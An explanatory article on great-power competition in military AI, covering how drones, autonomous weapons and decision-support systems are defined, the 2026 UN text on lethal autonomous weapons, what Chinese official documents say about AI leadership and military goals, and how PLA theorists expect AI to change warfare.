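# Great-Power Competition in Military AI: China's Stated Aims and Estimates of Its Drone and Autonomy Spending

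## What counts as military AI, a drone and an autonomous weapon

Great-power competition in military AI is the rivalry among states, above all the United States, China and Russia, to put artificial intelligence into weapons, intelligence work and command. Two claims about China recur in discussions of this rivalry. The first is that China has declared a goal of military dominance through AI. Whether its leadership did so can largely be settled from Chinese official texts. The second is that China's spending on drones and autonomous systems is known, often with a citation to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). This claim is harder to check because "drones and autonomous systems" covers several kinds of things, and the total depends on which of them are counted.

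SIPRI, an independent research institute, compiles data on armaments and conflict from open sources. In its latest yearbook summary, SIPRI (2026) put American military spending in 2025 at $954 billion and estimated China's at $336 billion and Russia's at $190 billion. Those totals cover entire armed forces, including soldiers' pay. Smaller states matter more to the subject than their budgets suggest. Ukraine has become a leading producer of cheap drones, and Israel built one of the oldest weapons that analysts call autonomous. There is also a long dispute over whether a Turkish-made drone selected its own targets in Libya.

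### Four terms that overlap

*Military AI*, the broadest of the three terms, covers any use of artificial intelligence by armed forces, much of which does not involve weapons. It ranges from software that schedules repairs or sorts satellite images to programs that fly aircraft.

A *drone*, or uncrewed system, is an aircraft, vehicle or vessel with no person aboard, whether a remote operator or its own software steers it. An *autonomous weapon system* is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. It could be an aircraft or a gun mounted on a ship's deck. A *decision-support system* is software that sorts information or recommends targets or actions to a human, who then decides.

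A single project can fall under several of these terms. The Pentagon's Project Maven, begun in 2017, used machine learning to pick out people and objects in drone video. It was military AI that supported decisions, and it relied on drones for that video. But the money spent on its software did not buy drones or autonomous weapons.

SIPRI treats the terms as distinct. Its yearbook summary lists AI-assisted targeting, autonomous weapon systems and drone swarms as separate items that armed forces now use routinely. Its research page, *Emerging military and security technologies*, lists artificial intelligence and autonomy in weapon systems as separate initiatives. But a SIPRI briefing that UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, listed for March 2026 included "AI-enabled autonomous weapons" as one part of military AI. The qualifier "AI-enabled" leaves room for autonomous weapons that contain no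 AI, and at least one such weapon has existed for more than thirty years.

American usage is looser. By early July 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered a new manager for "unmanned offensive and defensive systems". *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reported the order under a headline about "autonomous systems". At the end of September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) says is meant to fuse and enhance drone operations. If budget lines ever adopt the command's terminology, spending on remotely piloted aircraft will appear as spending on autonomy.

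### What states have agreed about autonomous weapons

The United States has had an official definition of an autonomous weapon since 2012, when the Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09. As revised in 2023, the definition covers any weapon that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the revision dropped the word "human" before "operator" but defined an operator as a person, so the change did little.

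Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes two neighbouring categories. A semi-autonomous weapon can engage only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised weapon can carry out the whole attack alone while a person watches and can step in. The Pentagon's policy does not require a human "in the loop", meaning a person who approves each attack. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, called that supposed requirement a myth, though Pentagon officials and world leaders often cite it. The policy does require "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase with no formal definition. American diplomats said in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level depends on where and how a weapon operates. By July 2026 the White House had told the Pentagon to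 review and update the directive within 90 days, so the American wording may change.

States negotiate the definition of an autonomous weapon under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. After years of disagreement, they agreed on common wording in September 2026, as reported in Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Paragraph 25 of the text describes a combination of weapons and technical components "operating together" that "is capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", without intervention by its human operator and with loss of life as the result.

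States share this wording, but it is not a binding legal definition. In the automatic United Nations transcript of the closing session, the chair calls the paragraph a "working characterization", and Türkiye's delegate accepts it only as a description that does not bind future talks. Two months later, the treaty's members met to decide what to do with the text. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers blocked a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The experts received two more years to draft an instrument, and states postponed deciding whether it will be binding.

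Earlier drafts of the definition, including the *Rolling text* (2025) of the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS), referred to a "functionally integrated combination" of parts. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Aurel Sari explains that a weather station may send data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without it, so the station was not part of the weapon under that wording. The new phrase, "operating together", is a looser test. In a network where one sensor spots a target, a program checks it and another machine shoots, the parts that make up "the weapon" may change from one attack to the next. The chair maintained that the new phrase means the same as the old one. This is useful evidence of what the negotiators intended, but later negotiators will argue from the wider text.

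The International Committee of the Red Cross was more satisfied. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called the July draft of the paragraph a "workable and principled definition". The committee objected to the rules attached to the definition, above all the lack of any ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

The American and UN wording also differ in a way that affects which systems count as autonomous. The chair stated that only a system's capability matters under paragraph 25, not its purpose or main function. In American practice, what the system is permitted to do also matters. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can reportedly carry out an entire mission alone. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still approve each attack. The Pentagon can therefore treat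 the Altius as semi-autonomous, while on the chair's reading the same drone, at the same price, would probably count as autonomous.

### Five hard cases

The simplest case is an armed drone that a pilot flies by remote control, with no AI on board. It counts only as a drone, because a person finds the target, chooses it and fires. *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), the first version of the US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy, did not apply to munitions that an operator guides by hand, such as laser-guided ones, or to unarmed uncrewed platforms. An army could therefore buy thousands of drones without buying anything the directive covered.

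A cheap quadcopter that homes on its target after losing its radio link is much harder to classify. Jamming cuts the link, often in the last stretch of the flight, and homing software lets the drone finish the attack on a target the pilot has already marked. Early versions of the American Switchblade 600 worked roughly this way. The drones in Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, the June 2025 raid on airfields deep inside Russia, had slightly more autonomy. Operators picked the final target groups on their screens, but the drones could adjust their flight after losing the signal and use computer vision to identify and prioritize targets.

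Such a drone is semi-autonomous in American terms because a person selected the target. The UN chair's explanation also treats a particular formation that the attackers have identified as their choice, but not a target that the machine picks from within a class. The classification is less clear if the situation changes in flight. Just Security imagines a swarm sent against a formation of tanks that scatters before the drones arrive. If the drones then hunt the tanks one by one, it is doubtful that the operator's original choice still covers each strike. With more permissive software, the same airframe could be an autonomous weapon. Ukrainian intelligence describes Russia's V2U, in use since February 2025, as autonomous, and it can reportedly select targets by itself. Some analysts concluded from a 2021 UN report that the Turkish Kargu-2 had attacked people in Libya with no data link to an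 operator. Its maker, STM, disputes that it acted autonomously. Purchase records give outsiders even less evidence of a drone's autonomy than the investigators in Libya had.

Israel's Harpy is a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then destroys itself in the attack. From the early 1990s it could detect, attack and destroy radar transmitters. The operator chooses the area and the kind of target, and the Harpy selects the radar to attack. This arguably makes it autonomous under the American definition and, on the chair's distinction, under the UN one, even though homing on radar signals needs no machine learning. Because a radar is an object, it is less clear whether the Harpy counts as "lethal". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* recorded an earlier draft under which a system able to kill a person still counted even when someone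 used it only against objects. The Harpy is also hard to classify in spending records, since it flies once and explodes, and a buyer could as reasonably enter it under missiles as under drones.

Targeting software with no weapon attached is clearly AI and not a drone. Whether it counts as an autonomous weapon depends on how much of the chain from sensor to explosion is considered part of the weapon. Sari argues that, read literally, paragraph 25 may count a program as a component merely because it can feed information to an autonomous weapon. States might then have to put the program through the legal review that the Geneva Conventions' first Additional Protocol requires for new weapons. It is unclear whether the negotiators meant this. The American directive has a similar gap. The company Scale AI promotes "agentic warfare", in which AI agents plan and carry out several steps of an operation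 and propose courses of action to commanders. According to Just Security, such agents have no obvious place in the Pentagon's categories. The line between advice and decision also depends partly on how commanders use a system. If a commander approves every recommendation within seconds, a system formally classed as decision support works almost like an autonomous one.

The last case is a commercial drone that an army buys off the shelf. It is a drone, but not an autonomous weapon when bought, because it carries no weapon until soldiers fit one. It may well hold its position or follow a route by itself, and many such drones also contain image-recognition software that their makers developed for photographers. The army may record the purchase under a unit's general supplies rather than weapons. This matters particularly for China, because its policy of military-civil fusion, under which the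 military draws on civilian firms and universities and they draw on the military, makes it hard for outsiders to tell military products from civilian ones.

The table sorts the five cases under the three headings that spending estimates commonly use.

| Case | Drone spending | Autonomy spending | AI spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted armed drone, no AI | Yes | No | No |
| Quadcopter that homes after losing its link | Yes | Only if semi-autonomous weapons count | Only if AI built into hardware counts |
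| Harpy | Yes, unless the buyer enters it as a missile | Yes | No |
| Targeting software | No | Only if software that feeds a weapon counts | Yes |
| Off-the-shelf commercial drone | Only if the count reaches general supplies | Only if self-navigation counts | Only if AI built into hardware counts |

Suppose an army spends $100 million on each of the five purchases in the table, $500 million in all. Depending on how broadly the table is read, its drone spending is between $200 million and $400 million, its AI spending between $100 million and $300 million, and its autonomy spending between $100 million, for the Harpy alone, and $400 million. Two analysts working correctly from the same complete and accurate invoices could thus publish autonomy figures that differ by a factor of four. Adding the three widest totals together would give $1.1 billion, more than twice what the army paid, because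 four of the five purchases appear under more than one heading.

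## What China has officially said about AI leadership and military power

China's leaders have published goals to lead the world in artificial intelligence by 2030 and to have world-class armed forces by the middle of the century. Writers on military AI often treat these two goals as one. None of the main official texts from 2017 to 2026 includes a goal of dominating other countries militarily through AI. Those who attribute that goal to China are inferring it, mostly from the other two.

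In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) gives the plan's goal as making China "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. That October, Xi Jinping, general secretary of the Communist Party, promised in his report to the Party Congress that the armed forces would be "fully transformed into world-class forces" by the mid-21st century, according to the bilingual text from CSIS, a Washington research institute. The nearest thing to an official statement on dominance is a denial in a defence white paper from the State Council Information Office. *China’s National Defense in the New Era* (2019) has a section headed "Never Seeking Hegemony, Expansion or Spheres of Influence".

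### Which texts carry the most weight

Chinese writing on military AI ranges from Communist Party congress reports to newspaper essays by serving officers, and in English translation an essay can easily be mistaken for policy. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, answers to the Party, so Party documents rank highest. The Strategist's *Xi’s CCP congress speech indicates a major push towards military intelligentisation* (2022) calls the congress report, which the general secretary delivers every five years, "a highly official statement". Five-Year Plans rank just below it. The Party's Central Committee adopts a proposal, the government drafts a plan, and the legislature, the National People's Congress, passes it. The version it passes is called an "outline", a label the Chinese government has also used for the longest and most authoritative versions of earlier plans, according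 to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

The AI plan and the white paper are also state documents, but they were written for different readers. The AI plan sets out work for ministries, companies and universities, though its translators call it "aspirational". The white paper is meant to help "the international community better understand" China's defence, according to its preface. It is therefore good evidence of what Beijing wants foreigners to believe, but somewhat weaker evidence of what the PLA has been told to do.

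Xi Jinping chairs the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA, so a remark in one of his speeches can matter more in practice than a paragraph in a plan. But outsiders usually get only a summary of leaders' speeches from the state news agency, Xinhua, rather than a transcript.

Officers' articles carry the least authority, even in official newspapers. Takagi (2025), in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, surveyed about 370 articles on military theory published in 2023 in *PLA Daily*, the Central Military Commission's newspaper. Of these, 132 dealt with the military use of AI. Some writers thought AI had a good chance of surpassing most human commanders, while others thought people would remain in charge of the battlefield for the foreseeable future. Takagi, a colonel in Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force, also reports that Chinese researchers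 argue the PLA can overtake the American military by adopting AI. This argument is the closest the Chinese material comes to a goal of dominance, but the writers making it have the least power to set such a goal.

### The AI plan of 2017

The State Council's 2017 AI plan set targets for 2020, 2025 and 2030. Chinese AI was to be in step with "globally advanced levels" by 2020. Some technologies and applications were to reach a "world-leading level" by 2025, and the field as a whole by 2030. The core AI industry was to exceed 150 billion yuan in 2020, 400 billion in 2025 and 1 trillion in 2030, with related industries at 1 trillion, 5 trillion and 10 trillion. The State Council acknowledged in the plan that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and had far too few of the best researchers.

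Most of the plan is industrial and social policy, with passages on farms, courts, hospitals and care of the elderly, and its military content is short. One of the six "focus tasks" is to strengthen "military-civilian integration" in AI, an application of the policy of military-civil fusion. Under that heading, the State Council wanted AI to support "command and decision-making, military deduction [war-gaming], defense equipment" and other uses. It called for regular contact among universities, companies and the arms industry, for civilian researchers to join major defence projects, and for AI to be "quickly embedded" in defence innovation. It also wanted defence AI to be adapted for civilian use. The plan also lists national defence among the fields where AI should be in wide use by 2025 and 2030.

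None of these passages sets a military target, such as a level of capability for the PLA to reach, a date for reaching it or a foreign force to match. The State Council discussed even uncrewed aircraft in commercial terms, listing them with speech recognition as fields where China already had an advantage and should create world-leading companies and brands.

The plan says that by 2030 China is to be "occupying the commanding heights of AI technology", a phrase that has probably blurred civilian and military aims more than any other in the plan. "Commanding heights" sounds military, and the 2019 white paper does use it that way, in a sentence about major countries that build new kinds of forces to "seize the strategic commanding heights in military competition". The countries it then discusses are the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Germany, Japan and India, not China. The Central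 Committee's 2025 proposal for the latest Five-Year Plan uses the phrase again, saying that China should seize the commanding heights of "AI industrial applications", according to the unofficial translation in Geopolitechs' *China's plan for the next five years (2026–2030)*. An author who quotes only "commanding heights" can apply it to AI technology, military competition or industrial applications, whichever suits the argument.

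### From a clause in 2017 to an "intelligent military system"

The Party Congress report first mentioned military AI in October 2017, in a long sentence about preparing for war. The official English translation is "speed up development of intelligent military", but the Chinese, 加快军事智能化发展, is closer to "accelerate the development of military intelligentization". *Intelligentization* (智能化, *zhinenghua*) is the PLA's word for the spread of AI through sensing, command and weapons. It follows *mechanization*, the move to engines and armour, and *informatization*, the linking of forces through computers and networks.

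The Chinese text of the report mentions intelligentization, as *The Strategist* said in 2022, although Takagi's 2025 article says it does not. The word appears twice, the first time in a passage on social governance, where the English version uses "smarter".

The mistake probably comes from *Xi Jinping’s Vision for Artificial Intelligence in the PLA*, Takagi's commentary written after the 2022 Congress, which compared how the two reports listed the stages of modernization. Xi's 2017 goals for 2020 covered mechanization and informatization, and the 2022 list added intelligentization. That comparison is correct, but the 2017 report mentions intelligentization two paragraphs after its list. Overlooking that sentence makes 2022 look like a sudden turn to AI, although Xi had already told the PLA to move quickly on it in 2017.

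The 2019 white paper said that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". Jamestown Foundation's *The Chinese Military Reforms and Transforms in the “New Era”* contrasts this with the 2015 edition, which used "intelligent" to describe a kind of weapon, alongside "stealthy" and "unmanned", rather than a form of warfare. The 2019 paper was also blunt about the PLA's weaknesses, saying that it had "yet to complete the task of mechanization", faced a growing technological gap, and "still lags far behind the world's leading militaries". In the same paper, the State Council accused the United States of innovating "in pursuit of absolute military superiority".

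In March 2021 China's legislature passed the 14th Five-Year Plan, for 2021 to 2025. In CSET's translation, the plan called for the PLA to pursue mechanization, informatization and intelligentization together, and to speed up work on "intelligentized weapons and equipment". It also called for joint military and civilian planning in fields including AI, biotechnology, new energy and quantum technology, and set an objective for 2027, the PLA's hundredth anniversary.

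In his report to the next Congress, in October 2022, Xi called on the PLA to "speed up the development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities", according to the official English version on the website of the Beijing Municipal Government (2022). He also wanted the armed forces to reach world-class standards "more quickly", but he did not change the mid-century target date. *The Strategist* points out, however, that the report replaced the general call to accelerate intelligentization with a call to continue developing it alongside the two older stages. This was odd, since mechanization was supposed to be largely finished by 2020. The article suggests that some in the PLA may have been wary of moving ahead to AI too soon, or that branches of the military may have been competing for money. Xi also told the PLA to study the characteristics of intelligent warfare, which suggests that it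 had no settled doctrine for fighting such a war.

English readers can easily miss the term "intelligentization" because the official 2022 translation renders it as "the application of smart technologies". A search for "intelligent" or "AI" does not find the sentence that adds it to mechanization and informatization.

The 15th Five-Year Plan covers 2026 to 2030. The Central Committee adopted its proposal for the plan on 23 October 2025, according to CSET's translation of the text. The legislature adopted the outline at the close of its session on 12 March 2026, according to Nishanth P's *China's new five-year plan reinforces PLA shift to ‘intelligentised’ warfare*. In the defence section, translated by Euclera, China promises to "fast-track the development of unmanned, intelligent combat forces and counter-capabilities". "Counter-capabilities" presumably means defences against other countries'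 drones and AI. China also promises "an intelligent military system". That phrase appears in a sentence about networks and data, so the "system" seems to be the whole force and the information that connects it, rather than a single weapon or program.

In *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power*, Tang compares the defence chapters of the plans adopted under Xi and finds that the intelligent military system and the development of data resources are new in the latest one. Much of the rest repeats earlier plans. Tang reads this repetition as a sign that earlier reforms fell short, above all in getting civilian technology into military use, for which the latest plan calls for faster channels. If Tang is right, the growing space given to AI in these plans reflects frustration with earlier reforms as well as ambition. Tang also notes that new regulations accompanying the plan leave commanders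 less room to comply only on paper, so the results may be better this time.

Xi used the phrase on 30 July 2026, at a study session of the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body of about two dozen people. He spoke after a lecture by an officer from the Central Military Commission's planning office. According to Xinhua's *Xi Focus* (2026), Xi called for more military use of "unmanned intelligent technologies" and better use of the network information system to "gradually establish an intelligent military system". Xinhua's Chinese readout uses the same adverb (逐步, "step by step"). Xi did not set a date for the system or compare it with any other country's.

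The Chinese readout puts political loyalty and the fight against corruption ahead of technology. It also includes a passage, missing from the English version, in which Xi told ministries and local governments to give the military strong support. The July remarks on AI added little to the plan from four months earlier. They matter because Xi, as commander, repeated the phrase to the people who run the country.

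The dates in these texts form two separate series:

| Date | Target for AI | Target for the armed forces |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with globally advanced levels | Mechanization basically achieved, much more use of information technology |
| 2025 | Some technologies and applications world-leading | None |
| 2027 | None | Goals for the PLA's centenary |
| 2030 | World's primary AI innovation centre | "Decisive progress" towards the 2035 goal |
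| 2035 | None | Modernization basically complete |
| Mid-century | None | World-class forces |

The 2027 entry is the vaguest, because Xi's 2022 report did not explain what the centenary goals are. *The Strategist* describes the ability to take Taiwan by force as a reasonable interpretation, and adds that American intelligence agencies have reportedly reached the same conclusion. That interpretation may well be right, but the public texts do not make AI the measure of success in 2027.

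### The case for reading dominance into the texts

China's official goals are to lead the world in AI by 2030, move that AI quickly into its armed forces, and then make those forces world-class. Achieving all three would give China a military that few others could match, and Chinese leaders have very likely drawn the same conclusion. In a 2022 commentary, Takagi takes "world-class" to mean comparable to the American military. He argues that the PLA might catch up through AI even if much of the force stays old-fashioned, as Germany beat France in 1940 with an army that still relied largely on horses. If China matched the American military and also led in AI, it would presumably end up ahead.

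In the white paper that disavows hegemony, the government also declines to renounce force against Taiwan, and it says the threat is aimed partly at "external forces" that might interfere. The most important of these is the US military. Under the 2022 report, the PLA must be able to "win local wars", and to win one against US forces it would need superiority in the waters and skies around Taiwan. Xi said in July that combat capability remains the final test of military modernization, and in the same part of the speech he called for more use of drones and AI. Together, these statements suggest that Xi wants AI to help give China military superiority in at least one region.

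Governments rarely announce that they intend to dominate their neighbours, and Beijing has edited its public language with foreigners in mind. *The Strategist* reports that the leadership stopped mentioning military-civil fusion in official documents in 2019 because of the reaction abroad, but kept the policy and described it as an "integrated national strategic system" instead. Officials could leave an ambition out of their documents too, which seems to be the best reason not to take the denials at face value.

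Some inferences are weaker than they look, though. *The Strategist* says Xi made it "clear in the report" that China would achieve "dominance in key sectors", but "dominance" is the article's word. In the passages it quotes, Xi speaks of a technological revolution, a shifting balance of power and "new strategic opportunities", and the sectors are industries such as new energy and biotechnology. Once an English sentence puts "dominance" beside Xi's name and a list that includes AI, a later author can easily repeat it as something Xi said about war.

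### The case against

Chinese officials openly say they aim to lead the world in AI. Their AI plan repeatedly uses the term "world-leading" and sets a year for reaching that goal. The military passages also set dates but make no comparable claim. Because the leadership was willing to state its ambition in AI, its silence about military supremacy deserves some weight. That silence is not conclusive, since a promise to lead in commercial AI attracts investors, while a promise to lead in war alarms neighbours.

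"World-class" is also a modest term for a plan to dominate, since a first-rate army can be one of several. In the same 2017 report, Xi called for "world-class universities", and the Chinese uses *yiliu* (一流, "first-rate") for both the universities and the army. Nobody reads the passage on universities as a plan to dominate other countries. The comparison is limited because armies fight each other, but it shows that the word alone does not mean supremacy.

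The stated purposes are also narrower than dominance. The Congress reports, the plans and Xi's July remarks refer to defending China's "sovereignty, security and development interests". "Development interests" is a broad term that could justify a good deal of activity overseas. Still, the promise never to "seek hegemony or engage in expansion" appears in the 2017 Congress report as well as the white paper, so it cannot be dismissed as a message only for foreign readers. The latest Five-Year Plan gives the purpose of strategic deterrence as "global strategic balance and stability". That phrase concerns deterrent forces rather than AI specifically, but "balance" is an unlikely word to use when declaring a goal of supremacy.

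China's public commitments to human control of weapons also count against the claim that it seeks dominance. In a December 2021 position paper for the UN weapons convention, Chinese diplomats called for weapon systems that use AI to stay under human control and urged major countries not to seek absolute military advantage through the technology. In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The 2021 appeal against seeking absolute advantage directly contradicts the dominance claim, at least as a description of declared policy.

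Human control is much less relevant than it may seem, because a promise to keep people in charge limits how an army uses its machines but not how strong the army becomes. A force whose officers approved every strike could still overwhelm its opponents. The commitments are also weakest where they would matter most. The nuclear agreement covers only one kind of decision. The defence chapters of the last two Five-Year Plans urge the PLA to build intelligent weapons faster but contain no promise of human control. Takagi found *PLA Daily* writers who wanted a human "in the loop", but they were giving their own opinions and could not bind the state.

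It is fair to infer from the public record that China's leaders want regional military superiority. They want to be able to win a war over Taiwan, perhaps against the United States, and have told the PLA to use AI in preparing for wars of that kind. The record gives weaker support to the inference that they want worldwide dominance through AI, which requires several further assumptions about what "world-class" means and what Xi has left unsaid. Whichever inference is right, China has not declared a goal of AI-enabled military dominance.

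## How Chinese military theorists expect AI to change war

Chinese officers and military scholars expect AI to bring about a new kind of war, which they call *intelligentized warfare*. China's official plans require the PLA to prepare for it but barely describe it. The PLA has also been "opaque" about its AI strategy, according to War on the Rocks, so outsiders learn most about the idea from textbooks, journals and newspaper essays. Some foreign claims about China's ambitions also come from these writings.

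### From engines to networks to AI

PLA theorists apply the three stages of modernization to war. In mechanized war, the number and quality of an army's machines matter most, and in informatized war, each side tries to see more than the other. According to *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead* (Bassler and Noon, 2021), the PLA learned about mechanization from the Second World War and about informatization from American operations in the 1991 Gulf War.

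Burke, Gunness and colleagues show in *People's Liberation Army Operational Concepts* that the PLA took decades to absorb those lessons into its strategic guidelines. Under the 1993 guidelines, the PLA was to prepare for local wars under "high-tech" conditions, and in 2004 this became "informatized" conditions. By 2015 the task was to win "informatized local wars", in which information was a means of fighting as well as a condition of it. Chinese strategists had concluded that modern wars are contests between networks of sensors, commanders and weapons. On this view, cutting the link between a fleet and its radar aircraft may achieve more than sinking one of the ships.

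Intelligentized war adds AI to the network. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a study by Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) for the American research institute RAND, explains the reasoning. Once an army has enough modern weapons and sensors, they produce more data than people can handle, so it needs AI to manage the data and speed up decisions. An army with poor sensors and networks would have little data for its AI to use.

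### What AI would do in an operation

Much of the Chinese work concerns the *kill chain*, the series of steps from finding a target to destroying it. Wang and colleagues reviewed more than 100 articles published in 16 PLA-linked journals between January 2024 and July 2025.

Researchers are developing sensing software that spots targets, detects radar jamming, works out what an enemy radar is doing and sharpens underwater images. PLA writers then want AI to combine data from land, sea, air, space, cyberspace and the electromagnetic spectrum, because separate intelligence systems now give commanders only a partial view.

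Chinese military writers on AI show the most interest in decision-making. Of the 132 articles on military AI that Takagi found in *PLA Daily* for 2023, 40 dealt with decisions, 27 with uncrewed weapons, 14 with "cognitive" operations and 10 with battlefield awareness. Some writers expect AI to take over decisions in phases. At first, a commander would ask a language model about similar battles in history. Later, the commander would give it general guidance, and it would draft plans for reconnaissance, firing or the whole operation. In the last phase, AI would dominate decisions from planning through combat.

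Two authors from an air defence brigade of the Eastern Theater Command, the PLA command opposite Taiwan, describe a system that would assign strikes itself, so planners would no longer decide in advance which unit strikes what. It would publish a live list of targets, compare the available weapons and the damage each could do, and match weapons to targets much as a ride-hailing app assigns cars to passengers.

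For the strike, researchers study missile trajectories and guidance in the last stretch of flight. Damage assessment gets less attention and is not among the six areas of kill-chain research that Wang and colleagues describe. This gap is notable because a system needs to know whether a strike worked to choose the next one sensibly.

### Swarms, commanders and the enemy's mind

A *swarm* is a group of drones that share information and divide up tasks. *PLA Daily* writers compare it to a flock of birds or a colony of bees, in which each machine is weak but the group could do things that no single machine could. They imagine swarms overwhelming air defences, and groups of uncrewed vessels attacking surface ships from the deep sea, where crewed submarines cannot easily go. Bassler and Noon also describe plans for crewed "mothership" fighters that direct drones in battle. A Chinese report on future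 air war, which The Washington Times (2026) covered, instead puts AI-controlled uncrewed systems in the lead.

In January 2026 Chinese state television reported that researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology were testing swarm software on real drones, and that one operator could control more than 200 of them. Such tests go further than the PLA publications that Wang and colleagues reviewed, which discussed swarms only as a concept and reported no use by ordinary units. Most drones in the war in Ukraine still have human pilots and do not coordinate with one another.

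Theorists also expect AI to help commanders, which matters to the PLA because it doubts the abilities of some of its officers. It uses the phrase "five incapables" for officers who struggle to judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make their own decisions, deploy forces or handle surprises. Software that drafts plans could compensate for some of these weaknesses. It could also let senior leaders direct more of the battle themselves. Bassler and Noon see a danger for China in this, because disrupting a highly centralized system affects everyone who depends on it.

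Chinese military writers use "cognitive" operations to mean two different things. Some mean propaganda, in which AI would study people's online behaviour, as advertisers do, and send them disinformation or deepfakes designed to change their views. Others mean a contest between commanders, in which the PLA decides so quickly and so well that its opponents lose confidence. Some Chinese theorists treat direct control of the enemy's will as central to intelligentized warfare, and a paper published by Japan's Ministry of Defense calls it the "core operational concept". "Core" seems too strong, at least for *PLA Daily* in 2023, where, by Takagi's count, articles on military decisions outnumbered those on cognitive operations by almost three to one.

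### A strike on a ship

PLA writers mostly discuss these steps separately. Put together, they might work as follows against an enemy destroyer several hundred kilometres off the Chinese coast.

A satellite image shows a ship, and a drone picks up radar signals nearby. Software matches the two, identifies the ship as a destroyer rather than a tanker or decoy, tracks it and estimates its next move. A decision-support system then compares a shore-based missile battery, aircraft and a drone swarm, and recommends sending the swarm to distract the ship's defences while the missiles arrive. Another drone films the result, and the software proposes a second strike or moves to the next target.

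How much of this a person decides depends on how far the PLA has moved through the phases that Takagi describes.

| Stage | Task of the software | Human decision while AI assists | Human decision once AI runs the operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Spot a possible warship | Where to search | None |
| Fusing | Identify and track it | Whether it is hostile | None |
| Deciding | Match weapons to the target | Whether to attack, and with what | Only the aims and limits set beforehand |
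| Striking | Guide missiles, divide tasks among drones | Whether to call off the attack, if the link holds | None, unless someone can still step in |
| Assessing | Judge the damage | Whether to strike again | None |

A hypothetical example shows why theorists care so much about speed. Suppose staff officers need 32 minutes to find, identify and track a destroyer and match weapons to it, and the commander takes another 4 minutes to decide. At 30 knots, the ship travels about 33 kilometres in those 36 minutes. If software cuts the staff work to 2 minutes, the whole process takes 6 minutes and the ship travels less than 6 kilometres. The commander's decision then takes up two-thirds of the total time, up from a ninth. As the software improves, removing the human decision becomes more tempting, even if nobody set out to do so.

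### What *Science of Military Strategy* contributes

Foreign analysts often look for an official version of the theory in *Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook from the PLA's National Defense University, which trains commanders ranked senior colonel and above. The postscript to the 2020 edition gives warfare's shift from informatization to intelligentization as one reason for the revision.

In *What I Learned From the PLA's Latest Strategy Textbook*, published in China Brief, Joel Wuthnow of the American National Defense University compared the textbook with its 2017 version. A new section describes a "rapid development of military intelligentization", and most of the chapters on individual services now list intelligentized capabilities among their needs. The navy chapter, for instance, calls for research on "intelligentized equipment". The textbook also describes a more advanced form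 of joint operations that spans land, sea, air, space, cyberspace, the electromagnetic spectrum and the "cognitive domain".

Analysts disagree about the book's authority. The China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force think tank, calls it a "capstone document" on China's current military strategy in its translation series, *In Their Own Words*. Mayer (2025) goes further in *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, writing that the book "codifies" AI as essential and makes intelligentized warfare the dominant model of future conflict. Wuthnow considers it teaching material, not "doctrine" in itself, although its authors probably had access to China's unpublished military strategy.

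Wuthnow's description fits the contents better. The new passage on intelligentization, in a section on "informationized local wars", describes the intelligentized features of those wars as becoming more apparent. In 2020, then, the PLA was teaching its senior officers that they were in an age of networked war, which AI was beginning to change. Mayer also writes that the PLA aims for "algorithmic dominance", but quotes nothing from the book to support the phrase.

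### The argument for overtaking on the curve

Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who directed the Central Military Commission's science and technology commission, called intelligentization a "rare opportunity" to "overtake on the curve", according to CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks*. The phrase comes from racing, where a bend gives the car behind its best chance to pass. China Policy's *military AI key to future wars* reports a similar appeal in *Study Times*, the newspaper of the Communist Party's main training school. Bassler and Noon found that theorists hoped for "leapfrog development".

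The slogan seems to depend on three unstated premises: AI makes the leader's old advantages less valuable, both sides can get the new technology, and China can adopt it faster.

AI may erode some old military advantages and strengthen others. If it lets one operator direct hundreds of cheap drones, a small fleet of superb ships may be worth less than it was. Wang and colleagues cite other RAND research suggesting that AI might favour quantity over quality, which would suit China, a leading producer of cheap drones. But the PLA describes intelligentized war as a third stage, after mechanized and informatized war. If it builds on those earlier stages, the side with better satellites, submarines and networks also has better systems for its AI to use, and some American advantages would grow with AI rather than fade.

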